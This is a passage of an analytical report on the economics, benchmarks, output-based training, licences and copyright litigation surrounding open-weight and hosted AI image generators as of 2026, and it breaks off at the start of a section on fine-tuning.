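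Labelling errors can also hide a good downloadable model. Artificial Analysis doesn't mark Alibaba's Z-Image Base as open-weight, though Nvidia lists Z-Image among open-weight models. It doesn't mark any version of Krea 2 as open-weight either, although Krea published weights in 2026. If Krea 2 Medium Turbo's weights were public, its score of 1019 would make it the best open-weight model of June in place of Ideogram 4.0, but the lag would still be nine months.

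### What the votes miss

Votes between two finished pictures don't measure how long each took to make. *Image Generators in the Arena*, an early account of Artificial Analysis's site, explains that the firm measures speed separately by prompting each model four times a day and averaging the results over two weeks. At that time, Midjourney v6 led the votes but took 85.3 seconds to make a picture, more than four times as long as DALL-E 3 HD. Voters also judge every model as its developer supplies it. A furniture shop that has trained a LoRA on its own catalogue may get better pictures of its chairs from FLUX.2 dev than from any hosted model, but arena rankings would not show this.

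Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a scoring procedure, can test particular skills. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* collects results for many hosted and open-weight models and adds Nvidia's own results for the downloadable image generator alone and for a larger system built around it. In the table below, higher scores are better, and a dash means the paper gives no score.

| Benchmark and what it tests | GPT Image 2 | Best other open-weight model | Nemotron-Labs-Image alone | Within a system of Nvidia agents | Within a system of GPT-6 agents |
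|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval, objects and their arrangement | 89.00 | 92.00 | 80.97 | 86.40 | 92.86 |
| GenEval2, a newer test of the same kind | 81.00 | 55.00 | 31.71 | 52.56 | 65.43 |
| LongTextBench, long passages of lettering | 96.00 | 98.80 | 94.30 | 97.00 | 97.98 |
| CVTG-2K, complex lettering | 90.03 | 94.80 | 84.11 | 89.63 | 92.53 |
| OneIG, mixed skills | 51.60 | 57.50 | 52.77 | 54.14 | 54.63 |
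| Qwen-Image-Bench, mixed skills | 65.23 | 53.53 | 46.36 | 51.33 | 52.46 |
| WISE, knowledge of the world | – | 56.50 | 46.30 | 88.60 | 91.50 |
| BizGenEval, slides, charts and posters | 83.2 | 13.2 | – | 64.7 | 86.0 |

How far downloadable models trail depends on the task. SenseNova-U1.5, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, scores higher than GPT Image 2 on both lettering tests. But on BizGenEval, which includes slides and charts, the best open-weight score is 13.2, compared with 83.2 for a hosted model, and FLUX.2 dev scores 4.9. Self-hosters therefore lose little quality on a poster with a legible title but most of it on finished slides and charts. Arena ratings average over both kinds of task, so they don't show this difference.

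The benchmarks have weaknesses too. GPT Image 2 has a lower OneIG score than every open-weight model in the comparison, yet it came third in the September votes, so high OneIG scores seem to reflect qualities that ordinary users don't notice or don't want. The comparison leaves out the newest downloadable models, including Qwen-Image-2.1, Ideogram 4.0 and H3-Image, so the gap on slides may now be smaller. Nvidia copied most rivals' scores from published reports and used the lower figure where reports disagreed, which slightly favours its own models.

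Nvidia's results also show that a score can depend heavily on the software around the image generator. In the larger system, a language model first plans the picture, sometimes after a web search. The image generator then produces up to four candidates, and another model picks the best. This raises the WISE score from 46.30 to 88.60 without changing the image generator's weights, putting it just above the 87.60 of Google's Nano Banana Pro. The paper doesn't separate the effects of planning, searching and choosing among candidates, but it seems that self-hosters could close much of the gap in knowledge by adding other software to the same image generator.

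The system that uses GPT-6, itself a hosted model, has the best scores. 凤凰网科技's *英伟达开放新生图模型权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026) correctly credits the wins over GPT Image 2 to the full system. Nvidia has released only the image generator, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model*. Someone who downloads it gets the scores listed for the model alone, which beats GPT Image 2 on one benchmark, OneIG. 凤凰网科技 adds that Nvidia's sample set-up uses four 80 GB H100 data-centre cards to make a 1024 by 1024 pixel image.

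None of these figures cover editing. Nvidia trained its model to edit pictures but published no test of how well it does so, and Artificial Analysis ranks editing on a separate board. H3-Image ranks first on both boards, which is more informative than ranking first on one.

### Learning from reports and from other models' pictures

A developer that stops publishing weights may still publish a technical report, as Alibaba did for Qwen-Image-2.0. Competitors can use such a report to avoid expensive mistakes. Nvidia's paper, for example, describes the last stage of training, in which the model generates 32 images for each prompt, a judging model scores them, and training makes the features of the better images more likely. In pilot runs, smaller groups gave noisy comparisons and often no improvement, so another developer can now start with 32. But a developer with only the report still has to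 pay for the whole training run and usually has to find the data.

Developers can also copy much of a hosted model's knowledge through output training, which means training one model on images or edits produced by another. This requires an account and a budget, but no access to the hosted model's weights.

Qian, Bocek-Rivele and colleagues (2025), in *Pico-Banana-400K*, describe how researchers at Apple built a dataset for this purpose from Google's hosted Nano Banana. They began with real photographs from OpenImages, a public collection. For each one, Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote an editing instruction that suited the picture, and Nano Banana carried it out. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then marked the result:

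- 40% of the mark was for following the instruction.
- 25% was for blending the change in without visible flaws.
- 20% was for leaving the rest of the picture alone.
- 15% was for sharpness, colour and exposure.

An edit passed with a score above about 0.7. If it failed, Nano Banana tried again, up to three attempts in all.

The process yielded about 258,000 successful single edits. Another 56,000 examples pair a failed attempt with a successful one, so that a model can learn which result to prefer. The remaining 72,000 are chains of two to five edits in which a later instruction may refer to an earlier one, such as adding a hat to a cat and then changing "the color of it". The 386,000 examples cost about $100,000 in total, or 26 cents each. That is far too much for most hobbyists but modest for a company or a well-funded university laboratory. Anyone who downloads the dataset avoids the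 expense.

*ShareGPT-4o-Image* (2025) applied the same idea to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its dataset is smaller, with about 91,000 examples. Roughly half pair a written prompt with a picture, and the rest also include an input picture. The researchers trained Janus-Pro, an open-weight model from DeepSeek, on this dataset in about six hours, using one machine with eight data-centre cards. With so little training, a student can learn its teacher's style and some new abilities, but it still depends on the general knowledge already in its weights.

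The teacher can also be an open-weight model. Nvidia's training collection for Nemotron-Labs-Image held about 374 million captioned pictures, of which Z-Image had generated 48 million. Nemotron-Labs-Image alone scored within about three points of Z-Image on all eight tests for which Nvidia gives clear scores for both, and on GenEval2 the scores were 31.71 and 31.00. The similarity may be a coincidence, since synthetic pictures were only an eighth of the collection, but it also fits the idea that training on a teacher's outputs brings a student up to the teacher's level more easily than past it.

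A student can also inherit its teacher's weaknesses. Nano Banana succeeded in 93% of attempts at a strong change of artistic style, but only 59% at moving an object and 58% at changing a font. Qian and colleagues discarded a case after three failures, which is partly why the dataset has 15,285 examples of style transfer but only 1,432 of changed fonts. Font changes are also rarer because they require a picture with lettering. The researchers left out some tasks, including merging objects from two pictures, because Nano Banana was too unreliable. A student trained on this dataset therefore sees the fewest examples of the edits its teacher does worst. Flaws that Gemini 2.5 Pro overlooks are worse, because they enter the dataset as examples of good work.

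Hosted models also keep improving while developers train on their outputs. Apple's researchers dated their paper 23 October 2025. In November, Google released Nano Banana Pro, which scores 114 points higher in the September table than the model they had copied. A developer training on their dataset would have been learning from an outdated model before the training run ended.

Contracts impose another limit. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, and Google's terms for the Gemini API contain a similar restriction. A company with a paid account takes a legal risk if it ignores these terms. It is less clear whether they bind a student who downloads a finished dataset and has no agreement with the provider. Providers can also close accounts that send suspicious numbers of requests. This doesn't require going to court, but it only works while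 the copying is under way. Training on an open-weight model's pictures avoids the provider's service terms, though the licence on the weights may have its own conditions.

### Cheaper training and faster copies

Each new model also costs less to build if its developer can reuse earlier work. Nvidia started Nemotron-Labs-Image from a language model it already had, which avoided training the network on English from scratch. Nvidia also used Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models to write captions and filter the data, and it used GRPO, a training method DeepSeek published in 2024. MiniMax likewise built H3-Image on its existing H3 model.

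The design of a network can save more. Nemotron-Labs-Image has about 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion of them for each visual token, which cuts the arithmetic to roughly a tenth. Each token covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels, so a picture needs a quarter as many tokens as it would with squares of 8 by 8. Nvidia also trained the model on small pictures first. A picture of up to 256 by 256 pixels needs at most 256 tokens, compared with 4,096 at 1024 by 1024, so the model could learn what cats and bookshops look like from sequences about a sixteenth as long. Nvidia ran 35,000 training steps at the smallest size, 90,000 at up to 512 by 512 and 70,000 at the largest.

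Boogu-Image 0.1 Base roughly matches the original Qwen-Image with 10 billion parameters, half as many as Qwen-Image's image network. Training it on the same number of pictures of the same size should take about half the computing, though a developer can use the saving to train on more pictures. In Nvidia's comparison, Boogu-Image beats Qwen-Image on both lettering tests and, by 51.00 to 48.48, on Alibaba's own benchmark, Qwen-Image-Bench. It loses on GenEval by less than two points. Qwen-Image was the best open-weight model for a few weeks in 2025, so its level had become much easier to reach. Boogu-Image is still far behind GPT Image 2, which scores 65.23 on Qwen-Image-Bench.

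Once weights are public, firms that had no part in the training can also improve them. Fal, a third-party host, has released faster versions of FLUX.2 dev and Ideogram 4.0 with their weights. Pruna AI, which specialises in making models run more efficiently, sells several versions of Ideogram 4.0 at different speeds. The September table shows how little quality some of them lose:

| Model | Firm | Rating | Price per 1,000 images |
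|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 dev | Black Forest Labs | 1000 | $12.00 |
| FLUX.2 dev Turbo | Fal | 998 | $8.00 |
| FLUX.2 dev Flash | Fal | 984 | $5.00 |
| Ideogram 4.0 (Quality) | Ideogram | 1011 | $100.00 |
| P-Image-Ideogram (High) | Pruna AI | 997 | $15.00 |
| Ideogram 4.0 Instant | Fal | 983 | $7.50 |
| P-Image-Ideogram (Very Low) | Pruna AI | 916 | $3.00 |

Ideogram's best setting costs thirteen times as much as Fal's Instant version, but voters would be expected to prefer it only 54% of the time. They would be expected to prefer it to Pruna's cheapest version 63% of the time.

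MiniMax did the equivalent work itself. *MiniMax H3-Image开源，10秒内生成4K图像* (罗, 2026) gives the company's own figure of under ten seconds for H3-Image to make a 4096 by 4096 pixel image. The article puts the speed at up to five times the usual level, but then gives one and a half to two times for the API's standard mode and three to four times for its fast mode, so the fivefold figure is a poor basis for a purchase.

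No Fal or Pruna version in the table rates higher than the model it came from. These versions lower the price of a given quality, but the eight models that raised the quality available for download all came from companies that trained their own. Black Forest Labs and Alibaba released two each, and Playground AI, Tencent, Ideogram and ByteDance released one each. Several of those companies now keep newer models on their own servers. Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.5 Preview, for instance, appeared in September without an open-weight label. Training on model outputs and better recipes reduce the cost of replacing such suppliers, but somebody still has to pay for a large training run and give away the resulting model.

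## Why do developers keep their best models closed, and why do some release weights?

A company that pays for a large training run has to earn the money back somehow. The simplest way is to charge for images through an API, in which case

profit = images sold × (price per image − serving cost per image) − training cost

The serving cost is what the developer spends on hardware and electricity to make one image. Suppose, for illustration, that training costs $10 million and serving costs $0.003 an image. At a price of $0.03, each image leaves $0.027 to cover training, so the developer breaks even after about 370 million images. Once it publishes the weights, other companies can serve the same model without paying to train it, so they can make money at any price above $0.003. If they push the price down to $0.005, each image leaves the developer only $0.002, and it has to sell 5 billion images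 to break even while sharing customers with the other hosts.

Black Forest Labs reported in June 2026 that people had made more than 51 million images with FLUX on Envato, a platform for creative work, according to Move the Needle. The developer in the example would need about seven customers with Envato's volume at $0.03 an image, or nearly a hundred at $0.005.

### How well the example fits real prices

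The table applies the example's costs to prices that Artificial Analysis listed on 29 September 2026.

| Model | Seller | Price per image | Images needed to recover $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideogram 4.0 (Quality) | Ideogram | $0.100 | 103 million |
| Qwen-Image-3.0 | Alibaba | $0.030 | 370 million |
| FLUX.2 pro | Black Forest Labs | $0.030 | 370 million |
| FLUX.2 dev | Black Forest Labs | $0.012 | 1.1 billion |
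| Ideogram 4.0 Instant | Fal | $0.0075 | 2.2 billion |
| FLUX.2 dev Flash | Fal | $0.005 | 5 billion |
| P-Image-Ideogram (Very Low) | Pruna AI | $0.003 | Never |

Both prices in the example therefore exist on the market. But Pruna AI is presumably not selling at a loss, so its cheapest version of Ideogram 4.0 must cost less than $0.003 an image to serve. Third-party hosts charge less partly because they have made the models faster, and a developer that used the same methods would cut its own costs too. The table therefore overstates the effect of competition by attributing the whole fall in price to it.

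A fairer comparison is between FLUX.2 pro and FLUX.2 dev, which Black Forest Labs released in November 2025 and sells through its own API. Their ratings are almost identical, at 1002 and 1000, but the company charges two and a half times as much for pro, whose weights it keeps private, as for dev. The two may differ in speed or in editing, which the ratings don't cover. Still, the company seems able to charge much more for a picture of about the same quality when it alone decides who may sell the model.

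Keeping a model closed doesn't guarantee that its developer can charge a high price, though. Meta charges $0.010 an image for Muse Image, a hosted model with a rating of 1112, so FLUX.2 pro has a better and cheaper competitor even though nobody else has its own weights. Sacra points to further pressure from OpenAI, which includes image generation in its $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription. Subscribers may see no reason to pay another company by the image.

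By the time a developer decides whether to publish a model's weights, it has also already spent the training money. The decision then depends mainly on how many future sales it would lose, which depends on how good the model is compared with its rivals. Ideogram probably had few sales to lose. By late September, 25 models had both a higher rating and a lower price than Ideogram 4.0 (Quality). A company with the top-rated model has many sales to lose, which may be why the models at the very top of the table are all hosted.

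### Other ways to earn money from a free download

Releasing weights can make business sense if the free model leads to other revenue. Black Forest Labs lets companies build prototypes with its dev models and fine-tune them on their own data for free, then sells them the commercial licence they need to use the result in a product. Users who never reach that stage cost Black Forest Labs almost nothing because they run the model on their own hardware. Sacra lists three sources of revenue: per-image API fees, annual licences for firms that run the models themselves, and large contracts with other platforms. Smaller customers can buy a licence on standard terms through a website or get one with other software. For example, the design tool Invoke offers commercial use of FLUX as a $30-per-seat add-on.

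Black Forest Labs' customers pay for permission to use its weights, so much of its licence business would disappear if it released its best weights under Apache 2.0. Sacra compares the company with Red Hat, which built a large business on free software, but the comparison is loose because Red Hat's customers pay for support and updates for software that any business may already use.

Alibaba sells cloud computing. According to *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026), its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has described models on users' own devices and models in the cloud as complementary. Wu argues that developers who start with a free Qwen model on their own machines later need cloud servers to run a finished product. They don't have to rent those servers from Alibaba, since a model under Apache 2.0 runs equally well on an American cloud. A report from the USCC, a commission that advises the US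 Congress on China, described open models as a way to lock users into Chinese cloud infrastructure, but any lock-in would have to come from something other than the model itself, such as better support for Qwen models on Alibaba's own service.

Nvidia seems to release weights to help sell its chips. This motive is inferred from its business, but its conduct is consistent with it. Nvidia publishes Nemotron-Labs-Image and also makes other developers' models run better on its hardware. It has also invested in Black Forest Labs, so it can gain both from that company's hosted sales and from people who buy graphics cards to run FLUX themselves.

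Outsiders may also improve a published model for free. By Jordamøn's count, developers had built 113,000 variations of Qwen models by January 2026. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* gives Alibaba's figure of more than 300,000 that August. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Jordamøn was describing Hugging Face alone and Alibaba also counted ModelScope, a similar site in China. Most of these variations are probably minor, and many are of language models. Sacra argues that such contributions improve FLUX and reduce Black Forest Labs' research costs. But they can also help a competitor, as with Fal's faster and cheaper versions of FLUX.2 dev.

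Recruitment is another reason to release weights, though it is harder to document. Researchers like their work to be widely used, and a popular model draws attention to the team that made it. But the reputation belongs to the researchers as much as to the company, and they can take it with them, as the creators of Stable Diffusion did when they left to found Black Forest Labs.

A company can also publish weights to weaken a stronger rival. A free model of reasonable quality limits what the leader can charge, and a company with few API customers loses little by offering one. This may explain Ideogram's decision, and it is a common explanation for the Chinese releases. The companies describe their aims more generously. When Alibaba and MiniMax promised new open-weight models in August 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026) gave the purpose as cutting costs and removing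 barriers for developers. The article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, so it is better evidence of how China presents these releases than of why the companies make them.

### How tiered release separates customers

Companies use tiered releases to get these benefits without giving up API sales. The free model has to be good enough for developers to adopt, but businesses must still have a reason to pay. Black Forest Labs relies on lower quality in some of its free models and on a restrictive licence in others. Any business may use FLUX.2 klein 4B for free, but its rating of 861 implies that voters would prefer FLUX.2 pro about 69% of the time. FLUX.2 dev matches pro in the ratings, but its licence is non-commercial. A small firm therefore has to pay if it wants FLUX.2 weights that match pro and that it can use commercially.

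The strategy becomes riskier as small models improve. If a future klein matched the current pro model, many customers would stop paying for pro, and Black Forest Labs would need a better flagship, a stricter licence or a longer delay before publishing. The company tried all of these to some extent with the FLUX 3 models.

### Black Forest Labs and Stability AI

Sacra estimates that Black Forest Labs was earning revenue at a rate of $96 million a year in August 2025. The following month it signed a contract with Meta worth $140 million over several years, which brought the total value of its contracts with partners, including Adobe, Canva and Snap, to about $300 million. In December 2025 it raised $300 million at a valuation of $3.25 billion, which took its total funding above $450 million. In October 2026 it had a team of 100.

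Black Forest Labs would have to sell 4.7 billion images at $0.03 each to match Meta's $140 million. This helps explain why a company can give away a model and still prosper. A customer as large as Meta wants support, reliable supply and legal permission, none of which comes with a free download. But depending on a few large buyers is risky. Meta released Muse Image in July 2026, and by September it had a higher rating than any FLUX model on the leaderboard, so Meta may need FLUX less when the contract ends.

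Stability AI published comparable models earlier and earned far less from them. The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2024 that the company had taken in less than $5 million and lost more than $30 million in the first quarter of that year. Stability's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, resigned in March, and new investors provided money in June. Around the same time, the company held back the largest version of Stable Diffusion 3.

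Licensing was only one of the differences between Stability AI and Black Forest Labs. Stability AI's early licences let any business use its models for free, while Black Forest Labs offered its flagship only as a hosted service from the start. A stricter licence would probably have brought Stability AI more money, but it could not have kept the researchers who left and had a better image model at Black Forest Labs by August 2024. Stability AI also paid to develop models for language, music and video, and it has not won customers with low prices since. In September 2026 it charged $0.065 an image for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, while Black Forest Labs charged $0.025 for FLUX.1 dev, which had almost the same rating.

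### Alibaba

Alibaba can afford to lose money on an image model if the model brings in enough cloud revenue. According to the newsletter Jordamøn, the company wants $100 billion in annual cloud revenue within five years and has promised to spend $53 billion on AI infrastructure over three years. Jordamøn also cites cloud revenue of $4.15 billion, up 18% on a year earlier, for the fourth quarter of Alibaba's 2025 fiscal year, which ended in March 2025. That is equivalent to $16.6 billion a year, which would have to grow by about 43% annually to reach $100 billion in five years. At 18%, it would reach only about $38 billion. Alibaba's cloud business has grown faster since, but the target still gives managers a strong reason to look for new things to charge for.

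The newsletter Jordamøn infers a link between the target and the closure of Wan, Qwen-Image and the largest language models. Alibaba's stated policy was to keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes" and reserve the most capable ones for paying customers. This tiered release by size fits the language models reasonably well, but it doesn't explain why Alibaba kept Qwen-Image-2.0 hosted, since its image network had only 7 billion parameters, small enough to be developer-friendly.

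In August 2026 Alibaba tried to publish its best language model and earn money from other companies that used it. Reuters reported that it planned to ask large commercial users for a share of the revenue they made with its next open-weight Qwen model. TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) reports that Alibaba already charged customers who ran its models on Alibaba Cloud, while those who ran them in their own data centres generally paid nothing. Under the plan, some of those running the models themselves would also pay. On 7 August negotiations were continuing, and Alibaba had not settled on a percentage.

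The plan concerned language models, but a similar share can be applied to the earlier image example. If a host sold images at $0.005 each and passed on 20%, the developer would receive $0.001 per image and need 10 billion images to recover $10 million. That is far less per image than the $0.03 it could charge by selling its own, but it would have no serving costs and could collect from every host at once.

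Alibaba published the Qwen3.8 weights that month with different terms for different models:

| Model | Licence | Who needs a separate agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Apache 2.0 | Nobody |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Qwen Community License 1.0 | Any company that sells access to models, or an AI assistant for coding or office work |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, the model behind Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-Max licence | The same kinds of company, if their total revenue exceeds $50 million in any 12 months |

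*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that a business using the largest model must also credit Qwen if its use exceeds 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. The Flash-Next licence, which Qwen published in full, has the same thresholds and requires the business to show the model's name in its product. It exempts companies that use the model only internally. It defines a host as a company that gives others access to a language model and meaningful control over its inputs, settings or training data, but not one that only passes requests on to another host.

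These terms target the companies that push prices down in the example. A bank can run the largest Qwen3.8 model for its own staff without negotiating, and a start-up can build a translation tool on it, but a large cloud company that wants to sell access must first reach an agreement with Alibaba. A private agreement like this would naturally include any revenue share. Oddly, the Flash-Next licence has no revenue threshold, so it is stricter for small hosts than the licence for the much larger model.

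Forkast concluded that Alibaba meant to tax or control any company that built a competing service on its technology, and noted that Alibaba's shares rose 7% in Hong Kong. The terms support that conclusion fairly well. The rise in share price is weak evidence, because Alibaba released a strong model at the same time and investors may have cared more about that.

Alibaba did not continue the arrangement with Qwen4-Max, which it launched three months later without publishing the weights. The company has not explained the change. Perhaps too few hosts agreed to pay, or it expected to earn more by selling the model directly. Its image models never had a comparable arrangement. The licence on Qwen-Image-2.1 forbids all commercial use without an agreement, so businesses cannot use the free model to avoid paying $0.03 or $0.04 per image for the 3.0 series.

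### Products with several parts

A hosted product often contains much more than one set of weights. Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba's hosted version, can process images, use built-in tools, and answer without reasoning at length first. The downloadable version can do none of this. According to Qwen's model card, the hosted version also accepts a million tokens of text by default, while the downloadable weights accept 262,144, which users can extend to about a million.

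The same is true of Black Forest Labs' image API, which expands prompts, and of the larger system that Nvidia built around its image generator. The developer of such a system may have no single file to publish, and other companies may own parts of the system.

If the surrounding software accounts for much of the quality, that can be a reason to release weights as well as to withhold them, because a developer can publish the image network and still sell something better. Black Forest Labs does this with FLUX 3 Image Klein. The company recommends that self-hosters also use its prompt-expansion tool, which can recover some of the difference, but they have to set it up and run it themselves.

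### Weights that nobody can recall

A hosting company that finds a fault in its model can replace the model the same day. It can also block a type of request or close a customer's account. Once it has published the weights, it can't withdraw them, only offer a corrected version and hope that people switch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this as the reason for delaying the gpt-oss language models in July 2025 while the company ran more safety tests. OpenAI published them the following month.

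Black Forest Labs likewise named safety testing among its reasons for releasing FLUX 3 in stages. Before publishing FLUX 3 Image Klein, it filtered the training data, trained the model to refuse certain content, and had an outside company, Cinder, test both versions. Both companies' safety reasons are believable, but they explain a delay better than a permanent closure. The tests took weeks or months, and both companies then published weights. Neither published its flagship, and the money a flagship can earn explains that at least as well as safety does.

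A company that releases model weights can do little about copies people have already downloaded. In December 2025, a High Court judge in London noted that every version of the Stability AI models at issue in a lawsuit had been retired (*Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, 2025), but the company had no way to remove the copies that people had been downloading since 2022.

### Copyright

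Getty Images, which licenses photographs, brought that case because Stability AI had trained Stable Diffusion on its pictures. Getty abandoned its claim about the training itself at closing arguments, so the court never decided whether training infringes copyright in the UK. The training had probably taken place in the United States. That left a claim for secondary infringement, which covers importing or dealing in infringing copies, even if someone else made them.

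Getty had to show that Stability AI had imported or dealt in an "article", that the article was an infringing copy, and that Stability AI knew this or had reason to. Getty lost this claim, but the judge accepted parts of its argument. Hogan Lovells explains that a download could count as importing an article, although nothing physical crosses the border. According to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, she also found that Stability AI imported the weights by offering them to people in the UK who then downloaded them, and that it would have had the necessary knowledge if the model had been an infringing copy.

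Getty lost its copyright claim because the judge decided that "the model weights are not themselves an infringing copy", as quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory. The weights result from patterns learned in training and do not store the photographs. Something made with the help of infringing copies is not itself a copy if it has never contained the works. The judge did find a small, historical infringement of Getty's trade marks, because some generated pictures included its watermark.

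The judge allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which no court had considered for an AI model, and thought the appeal had a real chance of success. It reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that a win for Getty might affect only the downloadable model, because people in the UK import the weights when they download them, but when they use the web version the weights stay on a server abroad. If that reading is right, a developer could avoid this kind of liability by hosting its model outside the UK, and would have a reason under British law not to publish the weights.

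A court in Munich reached a different view of what a model contains. GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs that ChatGPT could reproduce, and largely won on 11 November 2025. The court held that the model contained the lyrics in a fixed form, and was therefore itself a reproduction, because ChatGPT produced them, exactly or with small changes, when a user simply asked for them (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). It found that an exception for text and data mining covered the preparation of the training data, but not the copies that training left in the model. The court said that it did not need to settle how memorisation works in detail (translated by Taylor Wessing, 2025).

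The same court ruled against Suno, a hosted music generator, in July 2026. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards some of the original but still counts as a copy. They found infringement in the training, the model itself, the offering of it to the public and the songs it produced. Neither ruling was final at the end of that month, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026).

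The Freelance, a newsletter for journalists, says the Suno ruling directly contradicts the Getty ruling. The courts disagree partly because they had different evidence. The London judge found that Stable Diffusion stored none of Getty's photographs, while GEMA showed the Munich court that ChatGPT reproduced its lyrics. The German reasoning could still apply to at least some image weights, because in 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered about a hundred near-copies of training pictures from an early version of Stable Diffusion.

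The Munich court ruled against OpenAI and Suno even though they hosted their models, but hosting would make such a ruling easier to obey. OpenAI can filter its model's answers or replace the model on its servers, while a developer that has published weights would have to stop distributing them and could do nothing about existing copies. If a set of weights is a copy of the works inside it, every download also makes a new copy of those works. The Munich court did not have to consider this because neither company had published the model in question.

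Lawyers have linked copyright to closed models more clearly than developers have. Black Forest Labs did not cite copyright as a reason for the staged release of FLUX 3. Copyright is still a real risk, however, and Stability AI continues to face new claims. Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says* reports that Evox Productions, which photographs cars, has sued Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt in California over at least 100,000 pictures. The complaint is about training, so Stability AI could have faced it even if it had never published any weights.

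## What do the licences on downloadable models allow?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can still restrict their use through the licence. A company of any size may sell access to FLUX.2 klein 4B without asking permission, while a freelancer may not use the free download of Ideogram 4.0 to make even a $200 logo. The logo example comes from *Open Source Image Models* (2026), a guide by invideo, which sells hosted image generation.

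Permitted uses depend on the licence for the exact weights file, and a model's reputation or family name can mislead. Ideogram released its code for running the model under Apache 2.0 but the weights under non-commercial terms, and invideo complains that news coverage often quoted only the Apache label. Comfy's *MiniMax commercial licensing* corrects the common belief that MiniMax Music 3, a music generator, is under Apache 2.0. Even invideo's guide lists Krea 2 among the models that businesses can use without a paid agreement, although Krea 2's licence has a revenue ceiling. Invideo had repeated Krea's description of the licence as permissive and told readers to check it.

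One product can also come with more than one licence. NVIDIA lists klein 4B as ready for commercial use worldwide, but a separate NVIDIA licence covers its accompanying safety filter.

### Apache 2.0 and MIT

The Apache 2.0 licence covers FLUX.2 klein 4B, Qwen-Image-2512 and Z-Image Turbo, a 6-billion-parameter model from another Alibaba laboratory. The Apache Software Foundation wrote the licence for software in 2004, and it allows nearly everything a self-hoster might want to do. Whatever its revenue, a business may run the model, fine-tune it, sell the pictures it generates and charge others for access. The copyright permission is "perpetual" and "irrevocable".

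Most of the conditions apply to people who pass the model on. They must include a copy of the licence, mark the files they have changed and keep the existing notices. The licence gives no warranty and no right to use the developer's trade marks. A user who sues anyone, claiming that the model infringes a patent, loses the licence's patent permission but keeps its copyright permission.

The MIT licence, which Zhipu AI chose for GLM-Image, is a few sentences long. Anyone who shares the model must keep the copyright notice and the licence text. Unlike Apache 2.0, the MIT licence has no clause on patents.

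### Using the model and using its pictures

Some licences have one rule for running the model and another for using the pictures. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1*, which comes with FLUX.2 klein 9B, lets companies test the model and do non-commercial research with it, but not use it in production. They may use the pictures "for any purpose (including for commercial purposes)", except to train a competing model or do anything else the licence expressly prohibits.

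If an illustrator makes a picture with klein 9B for fun and a magazine later offers $100 for it, the licence's clause on pictures seems to allow the sale. But personal use counts as non-commercial only if the user receives no direct or indirect payment "arising from the use of the FLUX Model", and the $100 looks like an indirect payment. Another clause forbids commercial use of the model "or any data produced by the FLUX Model", and a picture is data in the ordinary sense.

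A studio that runs the model to fill a client's order is in a weaker position than the illustrator, because revenue-generating work falls outside the definition of non-commercial use, regardless of the rules for the finished pictures. The same problem existed before klein. The FLUX.1 dev licence, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces, also defined outputs separately from the model and excluded revenue-generating activity from non-commercial use.

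Published advice differs as a result. According to invideo, a business can sell pictures it makes by running klein 9B itself, while the reference site rgb.ir warns readers not to use the same weights for client work. Courts tend to interpret unclear standard terms against the company that wrote them, so a court would probably give some weight to the express permission to use pictures commercially. That permission protects selling a picture better than running the model to make one. It is clearest for someone who never ran the model, such as the customer of a host with a commercial licence.

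The question doesn't arise for the smaller klein 4B, which is under Apache 2.0, and its quality is only modestly lower. rgb.ir found Arena leaderboard scores of 1069.6 for klein 9B and 1030.1 for klein 4B. By the Elo formula, that gap means voters should prefer the larger model about 56% of the time.

The Krea (2026) licence covers Krea 2 Raw and Krea 2 Turbo, the two downloadable versions. It allows commercial use of the models and their pictures only by people and companies with revenue below $1 million over the previous twelve months. All revenue counts, including that of other companies under the same ownership. A business that reaches $1 million must stop commercial use immediately.

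Krea's definition of commercial use includes outputs, so a bakery whose revenue grew past $1 million might have to stop using a Krea picture already printed on its boxes. Users own their pictures if they comply with the licence, so the bakery could own a picture that it is no longer allowed to use in its business. Krea may not have intended this, but a growing company would be wise to ask Krea. A large client that buys a picture from a small studio is probably safer, because the client hasn't agreed to the licence and the limit applies to the studio's revenue.

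The licence on Ideogram 4.0's free weights prohibits commercial use of both the model and its images, regardless of a business's revenue. Paid subscriptions and the API include commercial rights, according to invideo. A freelancer can therefore sell a logo made through a paid plan but not one made by running the free weights at home.

Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron-Labs-Image both have research licences. Since 2024, Alibaba has released some small language models under a research licence that defines non-commercial use as research or evaluation only. If Qwen-Image-2.1's licence uses the same definition, it doesn't clearly allow even making birthday cards at home. Black Forest Labs' non-commercial licence expressly allows hobby projects and private entertainment.

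FLUX 3 Image Klein comes under the FLUX Kommunity License, which reportedly allows free commercial use by businesses with up to $5 million in annual revenue and requires content filtering. Black Forest Labs named the licence in its announcement but didn't give either condition, so a company near that limit would need to check the licence file that comes with the weights.

### Fine-tuning, sharing and serving a model

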